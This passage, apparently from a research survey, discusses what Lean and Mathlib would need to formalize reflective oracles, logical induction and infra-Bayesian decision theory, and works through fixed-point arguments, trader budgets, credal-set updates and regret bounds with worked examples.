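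The published proof uses a set-valued map, so it needs the one theorem in the table that nobody seems to have formalized. Mathlib lacks even the finite-dimensional version, according to Lean's *Kakutani fixed-point theorem*, which sketches how to derive it from Brouwer's theorem. *Combinatorial Proof of Kakutani's Fixed Point Theorem* (2018) proves it without Brouwer's theorem. Reflective oracles don't require either proof. A version of Brouwer's theorem in Mathlib would be more useful, since the step in which a logical inductor sets its prices also depends on a fixed point.

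Constructive systems have a further difficulty. Hendtlass (2016), in *Kakutani's fixed point theorem in constructive mathematics*, explains that the constructive form of Brouwer's theorem yields only approximate fixed points of uniformly continuous functions, and that even finding the right notion of uniform continuity for set-valued maps is hard. An approximate fixed point isn't enough here, because the reflection conditions require some answers to be exactly 0 or 1.

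### What an oracle machine is in Lean

Mathlib defines computability relative to an oracle that is a fixed function, so a repeated query always gets the same answer. A reflective oracle must answer each call independently. Suppose a machine makes the self-contradicting query from above twice and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. With independent answers, it outputs 1 half the time. If the random choice were instead a complete function from queries to answers, drawn before the run, the machine would always output 1. The definition of "reflective" would still make sense, but it would describe a different object, and the one-step rule for oracle calls would be false.

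Machines must also be data, since queries refer to them and a program has to list them. *VCVio*, a Lean framework for cryptographic proofs, has a flexible way to represent computations that call oracles, and may be a useful model for handling the probabilities. For reflective oracles, it may be simplest to represent a machine as one of Mathlib's existing codes for partial recursive functions. Given the input and the list of all coin flips and oracle answers so far, the code computes whether to output a symbol, flip a coin or make a query next. *Oracle Computability and Turing Reducibility in the Calculus of Inductive Constructions* characterizes oracle computations similarly, through a condition called sequential continuity, but it deals with deciding sets, not with probabilities.

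With this definition, the code is deterministic and never calls anything, and the oracle only affects the weights of the branches. A finite recursion defines the probability of outputting 1 within n moves, and λ(1) is the supremum of this probability over n, so the definition needs no measure theory. Mathlib's recursion theorem provides machines that can access their own code. If a code never computes its next move, the existence proof can leave the value of e unchanged, since classical logic allows a case distinction that no program could make. The limit-computable search can't make that distinction, so it would run each code for a bounded number of steps.

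Fallenstein and colleagues' original definition is harder to formalize than the 2016 version, which applies to all machines. The original allows queries only about machines that almost surely halt with output 0 or 1. Whether a machine does so may depend on the oracle, so the set of valid queries may too. The self-contradicting machine is a good first test of the 2016 definition in Lean, because every reflective oracle must answer its query by returning 0 and 1 with probability exactly 1/2 each. A definition that treats the oracle as an ordinary function to 0 and 1 fails this test, because no such function can be a reflective oracle.

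## What carries over to logical induction

Logical induction also uses a fixed-point theorem to set its prices. It deals with questions that a machine could settle by calculation but hasn't had time to, such as the value of a late digit of π. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that computes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence each day. If nobody can predict the digits efficiently, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 0.1 as n grows.

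Nobody appears to have published a machine-checked version of the logical induction algorithm or its main theorems. The nearest checked work is *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), which mechanizes in Lean a theory of programs that read an opponent's source code and, for example, cooperate if they find a short enough proof that the opponent will cooperate. Such a program makes no distinction among the statements it fails to prove in time. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as one way to assign something like probabilities to such statements.

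### The exploitation criterion

A deductive process is a computable sequence D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ … of finite sets of sentences. For example, D_n may contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it respects the logical connectives and makes every sentence in D_n true. A plausible world may still contradict a theorem that the process hasn't reached yet.

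A market gives each sentence φ a rational price P_n(φ) on day n. A share of φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A trader's trade on day n is a finite sum

T_n = Σ ξ_i (φ_i − P_n(φ_i)),

where ξ_i is the number of shares of φ_i that the trader buys, or sells if ξ_i is negative. Each ξ_i is a continuous function of the prices up to and including day n, built from prices and rational numbers with addition, multiplication, maxima and the operation 1/max(1, x). In a world W, the holdings after day n have the value W(T₁ + … + T_n), which counts each φ_i as 1 if it is true in W and as 0 otherwise.

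The trader exploits the market if the set of values

{ W(T₁ + … + T_n) : n ≥ 1 and W is plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A computable market is a logical inductor over the deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write down T_n in time polynomial in n.

A trader can exploit a market without a sure gain. Suppose the axioms neither prove nor refute φ, and its price starts at 1/2 on day 1 and halves every day. A trader that buys one share a day never spends more than $1 in total. On every day n, φ is true in some plausible world, and in that world the trader is ahead by more than n − 1 dollars, so it exploits the market. A Lean definition that required a gain in every plausible world would let the prices of undecidable sentences fall to 0.

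If the deductive process produces a contradiction, no world is plausible from some day on, and no trader exploits any market. Theorems about what logical inductors learn therefore need consistency as a hypothesis.

### Finding one day's prices

Suppose a trader trades only a sentence A and its negation B, at prices a and b. Since exactly one of them is true, it buys 1 − a − b shares of each, or sells them if this number is negative. It also treats A as 60% likely and buys another 0.6 − a shares of A. Altogether it orders 1.6 − 2a − b shares of A and 1 − a − b shares of B.

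To find prices at which this trader can't gain, Garrabrant and colleagues define a map that adds the number of shares ordered to each price and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The map is continuous because the orders are, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point. At a fixed point, the trader can buy only at a price of 1 and sell only at a price of 0, so it doesn't gain in any world. Here the only fixed point is a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, where the trader orders nothing. If the trader instead ordered one extra share of A whatever the price, the fixed point would be a = 1 and b = 0. The trader would then buy 0.6 shares of A at $1 per share, which can't make a profit.

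Applying the map repeatedly doesn't find the fixed point. Starting from 0.5 and 0.4, the prices swing more and more widely until they alternate between 0 for both sentences and 1 for both. The algorithm instead tries rational prices one after another until the trader's gain is at most 2^(−n) in every world. On day 3 the limit is 1/8:

| Prices of A and B | Shares of A and B ordered | Largest gain in any world | Accepted on day 3 |
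|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 | −0.8, −0.5 | 1.02 | no |
| 0.5, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.16 | no |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0 | 0.05 | yes |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0, 0 | 0 | yes |

Each test is finite, because two sentences have only four combinations of truth values, and the algorithm checks all four, including the two impossible ones. The proof uses Brouwer's theorem only to show that the search ends, since rational prices close enough to an exact fixed point pass the test. An approximate fixed point would be enough, so logical induction could use the constructive form of the theorem, which is too weak for reflective oracles. In Lean, Lyu and Li's version would be sufficient. According to Lean's page on Schauder's theorem, a contribution of Brouwer's theorem to Mathlib is pending.

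Continuity is essential here. Without it, a trader could buy one share when the price is below 0.5 and sell one otherwise, so that at every price it could gain at least 50 cents in some world.

### Budgets and the sum of all traders

Prices that keep one trader from profiting may let another profit, so the algorithm combines all efficient traders into a single one. It lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial. For each pair, it runs the program on input n for at most as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program outputs a valid strategy in time, the trader uses that strategy on day n. Otherwise, it makes no trade. Every efficient trader appears in this list. The time limit turns every pair into a valid trader, just as the repair described earlier turns every program into a semimeasure.

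Simply adding these traders together wouldn't work, because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's gains, so the algorithm gives each trader a budget. Suppose a trader with a budget of $10 has already lost $7 in some plausible world, and today's order could lose another $6 there. Only $3 is left, so the algorithm halves the order. The full order would have brought the loss to $13, which is over the budget, so the budgeted trader makes no trades after today. If plausible worlds require different scaling factors, the algorithm uses the smallest.

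Let B_n^(k,b) be the trade of trader k with budget b, where trader k starts on day k. The combined trader is

F_n = Σ 2^(−k−b) B_n^(k,b), over all k ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1.

The series includes every budget b because nobody knows in advance how much a successful trader will need to risk. Once b is large enough, the budget no longer changes the trade, so a program can add up the rest of the series exactly.

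If trader k exploits the market, then so does a version of it with some finite budget b. That version's contribution to F has no upper bound, and all the other versions and traders together lose at most Σ b · 2^(−k−b) = 2 dollars, so F exploits the market too. But the algorithm sets prices so that F gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on each day n, and so at most $1 in total. Therefore, no efficient trader can exploit the market.

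This resembles the proof of dominance for the universal mixture, which uses the fact that a sum of nonnegative terms is at least as large as each term. Here the terms can be negative, so the weights must satisfy the stronger condition that their sum stays finite when each weight is multiplied by its budget. The weights 1/((p+1)(p+2)), which work for semimeasures, would also work for the traders' indices but not for the budgets, because the sum of b · 1/(b(b+1)) is infinite.

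When the deductive process is contradictory, the printed formula for the budget rule takes an infimum over an empty set of worlds. Lean's Mathlib library defines the infimum of an empty set of real numbers as 0, which would cancel every trade and contradict the claim that a large budget changes nothing. Treating contradictory processes as a separate case avoids this, and that case is trivial because no trader exploits anything in it.

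### Betting against a universal mixture

Solomonoff's theory can also be read as a statement about bets. Suppose someone bets on every bit at the odds the mixture ξ implies, dividing their money between 0 and 1 according to a hypothesis ν. After the data x, their money has grown by a factor of at most ν(x)/ξ(x), which dominance limits to 1/w, where w is the weight of ν in the mixture.

The Solomonoff mixture ξ needs no fixed-point theorem, because its hypotheses don't depend on ξ's current predictions. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) allows hypotheses that do. Any measure that a program can compute from the predictor's forecasts is then in the hypothesis class, so dominance limits how much it can outperform the predictor. Kusum uses this to prove a calibration property that holds on every sequence, while Garrabrant and colleagues prove calibration for logical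 inductors by constructing traders. Both theories need a fixed-point theorem because bettors can see the current prices. Kusum uses it to prove that reflective oracles exist, while logical induction needs it again each day.

A bet on the next bit pays out one step later, but a bet on an undecidable sentence never pays out. Logical induction therefore values a trader's holdings by what they would be worth in each plausible world. Its construction does not use semimeasures, relative entropy or value functions.

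### What Lean already has

| Part of the construction | Supplied by formal universal induction | Other work in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| List of traders | The pattern, without the time limit | Polynomial time in Complexitylib |
| Weighted sum | Yes, with the stronger condition for budgets | Infinite sums in Mathlib |
| Sentences and plausible worlds | No | A library for formal logic |
| Continuous strategies | No | Continuity in Mathlib, but apparently no type of strategies |
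| Daily prices | Only if it includes reflective oracles | Brouwer's theorem, by Lyu and Li |
| Budgets | No | Apparently none |
| Proof that a program computes the market | Methods for exact computation with fractions | Partial recursive functions in Mathlib |

Polynomial time used to be the largest gap. In a Zulip Chat Archive thread (2024), Martin Dvořák wrote that Mathlib's Turing machines were enough for computability theory but needed a lot of work to support complexity theory. *CSLib* (2026), a white paper on a Lean library for computer science, lists machines with limited resources as planned work. Reservoir's *Complexitylib* now has polynomial-time functions and a universal machine that simulates any other with polynomial overhead. It also contains a proof that its machines and CSLib's define the same polynomial-time problems. Its encodings of trees as strings should help because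 a trader's program has to output an expression.

A different definition of complexity classes could make the time limit unnecessary. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Palalansoukî, who develops a Lean library for logic, proposed defining these classes without measuring the running time of machines. If the form of an expression guarantees that it runs in polynomial time, one can list all such expressions without imposing a time limit.

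A less obvious problem is how to represent a trading strategy in Lean. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that prices converge by constructing a trader that buys when a price is low and sells when it is high, while keeping its holdings between 0 and 1 share. The same idea is used to prove that martingales converge, but Mathlib's theorem assumes a probability measure, so it doesn't apply here. In the printed definition, the formula for the holdings on day n contains the previous day's holdings three times. Written out as a tree, it would contain 59,049 copies of the initial holdings after ten steps. The trader is efficient only because the paper writes strategies as lists of definitions in which later lines refer to earlier ones.

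A Lean author might naturally define strategies as an inductive type of expression trees. The algorithm would still work, but the convergence proof would fail as printed because its trader would be too large to write down in polynomial time. Rearranging the trader's formula so that the holdings appear only once would fix this proof, but later proofs use more complicated traders, so the type should allow shared subexpressions from the start.

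The logic is less demanding, because the construction needs only propositional logic, with each quantified sentence treated as an indivisible atom, and works for any deductive process. First-order proofs are needed when the process must list the theorems of Peano arithmetic, and for results about programs or the market's own prices. Palalansoukî's library, listed on Reservoir, covers first-order, propositional and provability logic. The concrete proof system that Duclaux and colleagues specify for their bounded searches might serve as a model for a deductive process with a limit on proof length.

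### The limit prices dominate Solomonoff's prior

Two theorems connect logical induction directly with semimeasures. Take new atomic sentences b₁, b₂, … that don't occur in the axioms, and read them as bits. For a string x, let P_∞(x) be the limit of the price of "the bits begin with x". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a constant C > 0 with

P_∞(x) ≥ C · M(x) for every string x,

where M is Solomonoff's prior.

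Suppose there is no such C. For each k, consider a trader with $1 that follows the rising lower bounds on M and buys shares in x when their price is below 1/(2(k+1)) times the current bound on M(x). With k = 3, the trader pays less than an eighth of the bound per share, so every dollar buys shares with an average payout of more than $8, weighted by M. Since no C works, the price of some string stays low enough for the trader to keep buying until the average payout reaches $4. At least one sequence pays as much as the average, and the axioms don't rule that sequence out, so the trader gains at least $3 in some plausible world.

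The same argument for general k gives a gain of at least k at a risk of $1. A single trader can then combine these strategies, running the one for k = j · 2^j at a scale of 2^(−j) for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It risks at most $1, and its possible gains are at least j − 1 for every j, so it exploits the market, which contradicts the criterion.

The proof uses the semimeasure inequality M(x) ≥ M(x0) + M(x1) only in the step from the average payout to a single sequence. In Lean, this step is an induction from the longest strings to the shortest, as in the repair of a program's output. The proof works for any lower semicomputable semimeasure, so a formalizer can prove the general result and then apply it to the universal mixture.

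The lower bounds also have to come from a polynomial-time program. On paper, it is enough to run the original program for n steps on day n. In Lean, this requires a proof connecting the partial recursive functions in Milovanov's library to the Turing machines in Complexitylib. Complexitylib's main results don't include such a proof.

Some formal work carries over without change. The limit prices form a probability measure on sequences, P_∞, that dominates every computable measure. If a library proves Hutter and Muchnik's convergence lemma for every dominating semimeasure, the lemma also applies to P_∞ and shows that its predictions converge to those of any computable source. The lemma doesn't apply to the prices on any finite day, which may be incoherent.

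### The converse fails

M doesn't dominate P_∞. The proof uses two sets of programs, those that output 0 on input 0 and those that output 1 on input 0. No program can compute a set that contains every program with output 1 and none with output 0. If one could, we could build a program with access to its own code that checks whether it is in the set, then outputs 0 if it is and 1 if it isn't, so the set would misclassify it.

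The bits can also represent a set of programs, with b_m true if program m is in the set. A program can list the axioms "b_m is true" for programs with output 1 and "b_m is false" for those with output 0, and these axioms are consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P_∞ gives every consistent theory of this kind positive probability, again by combining traders that each risk $1. So P_∞ gives positive probability to the set S of all sequences that separate the programs with output 1 from those with output 0.

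M gives S probability 0. Suppose the probability were 0.1. For some length, the strings that begin a sequence in S have a total weight of at most 0.12, and a program can store this finite list. To classify program m, it extends these strings past bit m and waits until the lower bounds on their weights total at least 0.08. It then chooses the value of bit m with more weight, which has at least 0.04. If that value were wrong, at most 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08 would remain for S, less than the assumed 0.1. The program would therefore compute a separating set, which is impossible.

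M likewise gives probability 0 to the complete consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, while P_∞ gives them positive probability, so conditioning M on more and more axioms isn't a reliable way to form beliefs about mathematics. It also follows that P_∞ isn't lower semicomputable, since M would otherwise dominate it.

A formal proof needs Mathlib's recursion theorem, finite sums of semimeasure values, and the result about consistent theories. Only the last of these involves traders, so most of the proof could go into a library for universal induction now.

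### How much work the two projects share

An easier first target would leave out efficiency. For any countable class of traders, the same construction gives prices that none of them can exploit, and using exact fixed points makes a search unnecessary. If the class contains all computable traders, the proofs of convergence, coherence and both domination theorems still work. Expression trees are enough because their size doesn't matter, and nobody has to slow down the approximations to M. But no program would compute this market, so this version can't replace the original theorem. It also wouldn't cover results about a market's beliefs about its own prices, because those require axioms that can describe the market as a program.

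These estimates are rough because no finished project provides line counts for comparison. A complete formalization of universal induction would probably save less than a tenth of the work on the logical induction algorithm. It would supply the pattern for listing programs, the handling of weighted sums and some methods for computing with fractions, but not the strategies, budgets, plausible worlds or time bounds, which make up most of the algorithm. It might save about a third of the work on the two domination theorems, or half in the version without efficiency, because their proofs use semimeasures and lower approximations throughout.

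The estimate for the algorithm would rise if the library also included reflective oracles, since the algorithm and the oracles both use Brouwer's theorem for cubes. Even then, someone whose main goal is logical induction would do better to start from Complexitylib and the logic library than from AIXI.

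## What carries over to infra-Bayesianism

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis may describe only part of the environment. For example, it might specify only that every second bit is 0. An agent can use such a hypothesis even if no program could produce the other bits. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, mention agents that must learn about each other as one reason for wanting such a theory. They consider the grain-of-truth problem still open, despite progress with reflective oracles, because nobody has found a class of strategies that is both general and natural.

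### Credal sets

A credal set is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. If at most a quarter of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are black, the credal set contains every distribution that gives red a probability between 0 and 1/4. The value of a choice with utility f is its lowest expected utility over the set C:

E_C(f) = min E_p(f), over all p in C.

A bet that pays 1 if the ball is black is worth 3/4, and a bet that pays 1 if it is red is worth 0. Under a single distribution, the two values would add up to 1.

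An agent with several hypotheses gives each a prior weight and maximizes the weighted sum of their worst cases. This is less pessimistic than it sounds, because the hypothesis that anything may happen gives every policy the same worst case and so does not affect which policy the agent chooses.

Credal sets are much older than infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy and Pathak credit the term to Isaac Levi and a general theory of such sets to Peter Walley. The newer part is combining them with reinforcement learning, where an agent must repeatedly act, observe and revise its beliefs.

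### Why conditioning every member fails

The obvious way to update a credal set, conditioning every distribution in it on the observation, can make an agent abandon its best plan. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2011) gives a small example. An agent sees a signal X, which is 0 or 1, and then guesses a hidden bit Y, scoring 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3, but knows nothing about how X and Y are related. Before seeing X, its best plan is to guess 1 whatever X is, which scores 2/3 on average under every distribution in the set.

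Now suppose it sees X = 0. In one of the distributions, X is 0 exactly when Y is 1, and in another, X is 0 exactly when Y is 0. After conditioning, Y is certainly 1 under the first and certainly 0 under the second. Both guesses have a worst case of 0, so the agent prefers to flip a coin, which earns 1/2. The same happens if it sees X = 1, so the agent always gives up a plan worth 2/3 for one worth 1/2.

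The infra-Bayesian update doesn't rescale each distribution to total 1. It keeps the original probabilities of the outcomes that are still possible, and adds a number b, the expected reward from the branch that didn't happen. Here b is the probability that X = 1 and Y = 1, because the agent planned to guess 1 there too. Every distribution in the set is a mixture of the four in the table:

| Distribution | Probability of X = 0, Y = 1 | Probability of X = 0, Y = 0 | b | Guess 1 | Guess 0 | Flip a coin |
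|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 exactly when Y = 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| X = 0 exactly when Y = 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 5/6 |
| X is always 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| X is always 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Worst case | | | | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Guessing 1 is still best, as planned. Grünwald and Halpern explain the difference as two games against a bookie who chooses the distribution. The original plan is right if the bookie chooses before X is known, and conditioning is right if the bookie may choose after seeing X. With the number b, the agent still chooses as it should in the first game.

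The update depends on what the agent would have done in the other branch. If it had planned to flip a coin after X = 1, flipping a coin after X = 0 would also be best, with a worst case of 1/2. So no change in a single branch improves the plan of always flipping a coin, although guessing 1 in both branches is better. In AIXI's theory, a policy that takes a best action after every history is optimal, and the proof that an optimal policy exists relies on this. The analogous statement is false in infra-Bayesianism. The correct, weaker theorem is that if two plans differ only after a certain observation, the updated values rank them in the same order as the original values.

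Conditioning does work for sets that Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider call rectangular. A rectangular set contains every distribution formed by combining the probabilities of X from one member with the probabilities of Y given X from others. Grünwald and Halpern prove that, for these sets, the plans before and after conditioning agree if every member gives every observation a positive probability.

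*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series of posts, defines supra-MDPs, which are Markov decision processes with a credal set of distributions over the next state for each state and action. If an adversary can choose from these sets afresh at every step, a property called rectangularity, AIXI's expectimax recursion still works, with a minimum over the credal set inserted between the maximum and the sum. But a prior over several such hypotheses generally destroys rectangularity. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under one, Y is 1 and X can have any distribution. Under the other, Y is 0 and X is a fair coin. Some members of the mixture make Y = 0 certain after X = 0, and others make it certain after X = 1. A rectangular set would therefore also have to contain a distribution in which Y is always 0, but Y is 1 with probability 1/2 under every member of the mixture.

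### Infradistributions

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's more general beliefs consist of pairs like those in the table. A pair (m, b) is a measure m, whose total need not be 1, and a number b ≥ 0. For a set H of pairs and a continuous utility f with values between 0 and 1, the expectation is

E_H(f) = inf ( m(f) + b ), over all (m, b) in H,

where m(f) is the integral of f with respect to m. An infradistribution is a closed, convex set of pairs with E_H(0) = 0 and E_H(1) = 1, plus some technical conditions. One condition requires the set to include every pair that can be added without changing any expectation, so that two different sets never represent the same belief. For this to work, the definition also has to allow measures with negative parts, as long as b is large enough to compensate. A credal set corresponds to the case where, before these additions, every m has total 1 and every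 b is 0.

To update on an event, let g be the utility the agent would get if the event didn't happen, and write [f, g] for the function that equals f on the event and g elsewhere. Then

E_new(f) = ( E_H[f, g] − E_H[0, g] ) / ( E_H[1, g] − E_H[0, g] ).

For a single probability distribution, g cancels out and the formula reduces to ordinary conditioning. In the example, E_H[0, g] = 0 and E_H[1, g] = 2/3, and the formula simplifies to the value of f at Y = 1. The updated agent ranks its options as if Y were certain to be 1, although the probability of Y = 1 was only 2/3. An updated infradistribution is therefore a tool for ranking plans and shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how likely things are.

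The denominator is 0 if nothing that happens after the observation can affect the worst case. Lean would then return 0 for every f, and the result would not be an infradistribution because E_new(1) should be 1. The unscaled values E_H[f, g] are enough to choose an action, so a library could define those first and rescale only when the denominator is positive.

Lean definitions could also avoid sets of measures. Kosoy and Appel prove that infradistributions correspond exactly to monotone, concave, uniformly continuous functions h from continuous utilities to numbers, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Grünwald and Halpern cite the older counterpart for credal sets, a one-to-one correspondence with what Walley calls coherent lower previsions. If an infradistribution is defined as such an h, the update is the formula above, mixtures are weighted sums, and two beliefs are equal when they give every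 utility the same value. The correspondence with sets can be proved later.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an implemented agent that plans with finite representations of such pairs. Finite lists of pairs with rational entries, like the table above, would make good tests for a formal definition.

### An optimal policy exists

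Suppose there are finitely many actions and percepts, and u is a continuous utility function on infinite histories. Each hypothesis i is a nonempty set of environments with weight w_i, and the weights add up to at most 1. The theorem states that some policy π maximizes

Σ w_i inf E_μ^π(u), where the infimum is over all environments μ in hypothesis i,

and E_μ^π is the expectation when π interacts with μ.

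The usual proof shows that the credal set of history distributions a policy may produce changes continuously with the policy. The distance between two distributions is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, the largest difference between their expectations of any function whose values at two histories differ by no more than the distance between those histories. The distance between two credal sets is the Hausdorff metric, the greatest distance from a distribution in either set to the nearest distribution in the other.

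When utility depends only on the history, a shorter proof avoids both metrics. If two policies agree for the first T steps, then in any environment they produce the same distribution over the first T steps. Their expected utilities therefore differ by at most δ_T, the largest difference in utility between two histories that agree for T steps. This bound is the same for all environments, so it also holds for the worst cases and their weighted sum. δ_T tends to 0, as it does for AIXI with a general utility, so the total value is a continuous function of the policy. A deterministic policy picks one of finitely many actions for each history, so the space of policies is compact by Tychonoff's theorem. A continuous function on a compact space attains its maximum, so an optimal policy exists.

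This proof doesn't require the sets of environments to be closed or convex. It also proves that an optimal policy exists for AIXI, where each set contains a single environment. A library that uses this proof instead of working backwards from a finite horizon would cover both theories.

For AIXI, some deterministic policy is always as good as any random one. This is false when policies are judged by their worst case. If an agent gets a reward of 1 for correctly guessing a bit it knows nothing about, a fixed guess guarantees an expected reward of only 0, while a coin flip guarantees 1/2. Kosoy and Appel use deterministic policies and model a random number generator as part of the environment, which also allows for a biased or insecure generator. A theorem in Lean therefore has to specify which policies it covers.

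The proof also assumes that environments respond only to actions. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills a box according to what it expects the agent to do, so the environment depends on the agent's policy. Such problems are a major motivation for infra-Bayesianism, and *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* works through several of them. AIXI's environments have no input for the policy, so this part would need new definitions.

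### A learner that doesn't need the whole truth

Existence doesn't guarantee that an agent learns anything. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a master's thesis, studies a simple learning problem with credal sets. In each of T rounds, the agent chooses an option, called an arm. An adversary then chooses a distribution from that arm's credal set, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from it and gets a reward that depends on the arm and the outcome. The agent knows a class of possible assignments of credal sets to arms, but not which one is true. Let V* be the highest worst-case expected reward of any arm under the true assignment. The regret is TV* minus the agent's expected total reward, so it compares the agent with someone who knows the credal sets but not the adversary's choices.

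Kosoy and Pathak consider hypotheses that relate the arm to the mean outcome by linear equations. The adversary controls any part of the outcome that the equations leave undetermined. Under a technical condition on the equations, a polynomial-time algorithm has regret of about √T, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm does much better in the worst case, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case. Several small generalizations make the problem NP-hard.

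The warm-up algorithm has regret of about T^(2/3) and a simpler proof. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of combinations of arms and mean outcomes that it considers possible, and plays in blocks of n rounds. If some arm has no possible mean in the ellipsoid, the learner plays that arm. Otherwise it plays the arm with the best worst case within the ellipsoid. After each block, it averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it, which happens only about log n times. If the average lies inside, the block's average reward was at least the worst case the learner had computed. That worst case is at most about 1/√n below V*, so the total regret is about n + T/√n. For a million rounds and blocks of 10,000, both terms are 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

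The learner may never discover all the equations. If the adversary never uses part of its freedom, the learner can't find out that this freedom exists, but it loses nothing by not knowing.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends this approach to problems with states. One kind of hypothesis has a recommended action for each state and specifies only that, if the agent takes that action, the expected reward plus some function of the next state will be at least a certain number. It predicts nothing about the other actions.

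These regret theorems may be easier to formalize than the general theory. Lean Machine Learning's environments can already depend on the whole history, so an adversary is an environment. A hypothesis can be the condition that every outcome distribution in an environment lies in the arm's credal set, and the theorem then bounds the regret in every environment that satisfies it. This requires no topology on sets of measures. The work would be in the concentration inequalities and the geometry of ellipsoids. The claim about polynomial time could be a separate theorem.

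### Which parts the two theories share

| Component | AIXI | Infra-Bayesianism | Starting point in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure on infinite histories | Needed | Needed | Ionescu-Tulcea theorem in Mathlib |
| Discounting, continuous utility | Needed | Needed | Limits and sums in Mathlib |
| Compact space of policies | Optional | Needed | Tychonoff's theorem in Mathlib |
| Compact space of measures | Not needed | For worst cases that are attained | Weak topology on probability measures in Mathlib |
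| Metrics on measures and on sets | Not needed | For continuity of credal sets | Lévy–Prokhorov and Hausdorff distances in Mathlib |
| Convex duality | Not needed | To translate between sets and functions | Hahn–Banach theorem in Mathlib |
| Minimax theorems | Not needed | To swap the order of agent and adversary | Lyu and Li's proof of Nash equilibria, for finite games |
| Semimeasures and complexity | Needed | Only for a simplicity prior | Milovanov's library |

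Some of the extra items are easier than they look. With finite alphabets, a measure on infinite histories is determined by its values on finite histories. These values are numbers between 0 and 1 that satisfy the additivity equations. The set of solutions is a closed subset of a product of intervals, so it is compact by Tychonoff's theorem. The Lévy–Prokhorov metric gives the same convergence on this space as the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, so it can replace that metric in continuity arguments.

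Semicontinuity, meaning that a function can jump in only one direction, also appears in both theories. For a fixed closed credal set and a continuous utility, the minimum expected utility is attained because expectations are continuous in the measure. It is still attained if the utility is only lower semicontinuous. Proving that a best policy exists needs the opposite condition, that the value is upper semicontinuous in the policy. A general lemma about maxima of upper semicontinuous functions on compact spaces would therefore be more useful than one about continuous functions.

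Algorithmic information theory is needed only for an infra-Bayesian counterpart of AIXI that gives simpler hypotheses more weight. One proposal uses programs that can consult an arbitrary oracle. Each program's hypothesis is the closed convex hull of the environments it produces with all possible oracles, and shorter programs get more weight. The programs would be listed and weighted much as they are for AIXI. Another proposal describes hypotheses in a special logic, but nobody has found a working semantics for the logic's higher-order version, partly because intersecting two sets of measures isn't a continuous operation.

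An AIXI library with general utilities and arbitrary weights would probably provide most of the existence theorem above, but it would provide very little of the theory of infradistributions. For the regret bounds, it would provide only the basic interaction model.

### A semimeasure as a set of measures

Semimeasures provide a more direct link, because the Choquet value of Wyeth and Hutter is already a worst-case expectation. The worst case is taken over the core of the semimeasure ν, which is the set of probability measures p with p(A) ≥ ν(A) for all events A. Informally, each member of the core distributes the probability that ν loses after a string x among the infinite continuations of x, and any distribution is allowed. One of their examples loses half its weight before the first bit and otherwise behaves like a fair coin. Its core consists of every mixture of half a fair coin and half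 an arbitrary measure, so a bet that pays 1 if the first bit is 1 has a worst-case expected payoff of 1/4.

If we complete each component of a mixture and mix the results, we get a completion of the mixture, and every completion of the mixture arises this way. The universal mixture can therefore serve as a prior over credal sets, one for each semimeasure.

But these credal sets are very limited. For example, no semimeasure can represent the hypothesis that every second bit is 0 and the others are unknown. If its core includes all measures that fit this hypothesis, it must give both 0 and 1 probability 0 as first bits, since some of those measures rule out 0 and others rule out 1. It then loses all its weight before the first bit, and its core contains every measure, including those that violate the hypothesis. A semimeasure can represent complete ignorance from some point on, but not ignorance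 about one bit followed by knowledge of the next. Using the Choquet value therefore doesn't give AIXI the infra-Bayesian guarantees for partly described environments.

A problem also arises when the agent acts, because the core of a semimeasure on whole histories includes continuations in which the agent's own actions violate its policy. This matters only if utility depends on actions as well as rewards, since the worst case may then include an action that the agent would never take. A formalization should complete the environment first and then let the policy interact with the result.

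### What Lean has checked

Nobody appears to have published a formalization of infradistributions, their update rule or infra-Bayesian policies in a proof assistant. The closest formal objects come from the study of programming languages, which Degenne notes also motivated most formal work on Markov kernels outside Lean. *Lean Formalization of the Convex Powerdomain* represents the results of programs that make both random choices and choices with no known probabilities. It uses sets of distributions that are nonempty, convex, closed and closed upward in a certain order. In the standard version, this order compares distributions whose totals may be less than 1. Closing a single distribution upward then adds every way of assigning its missing probability, much like the core of a semimeasure. The library includes proofs that one can run such programs in sequence and take limits of increasing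 chains. Its description doesn't mention utilities, the number b or updating.

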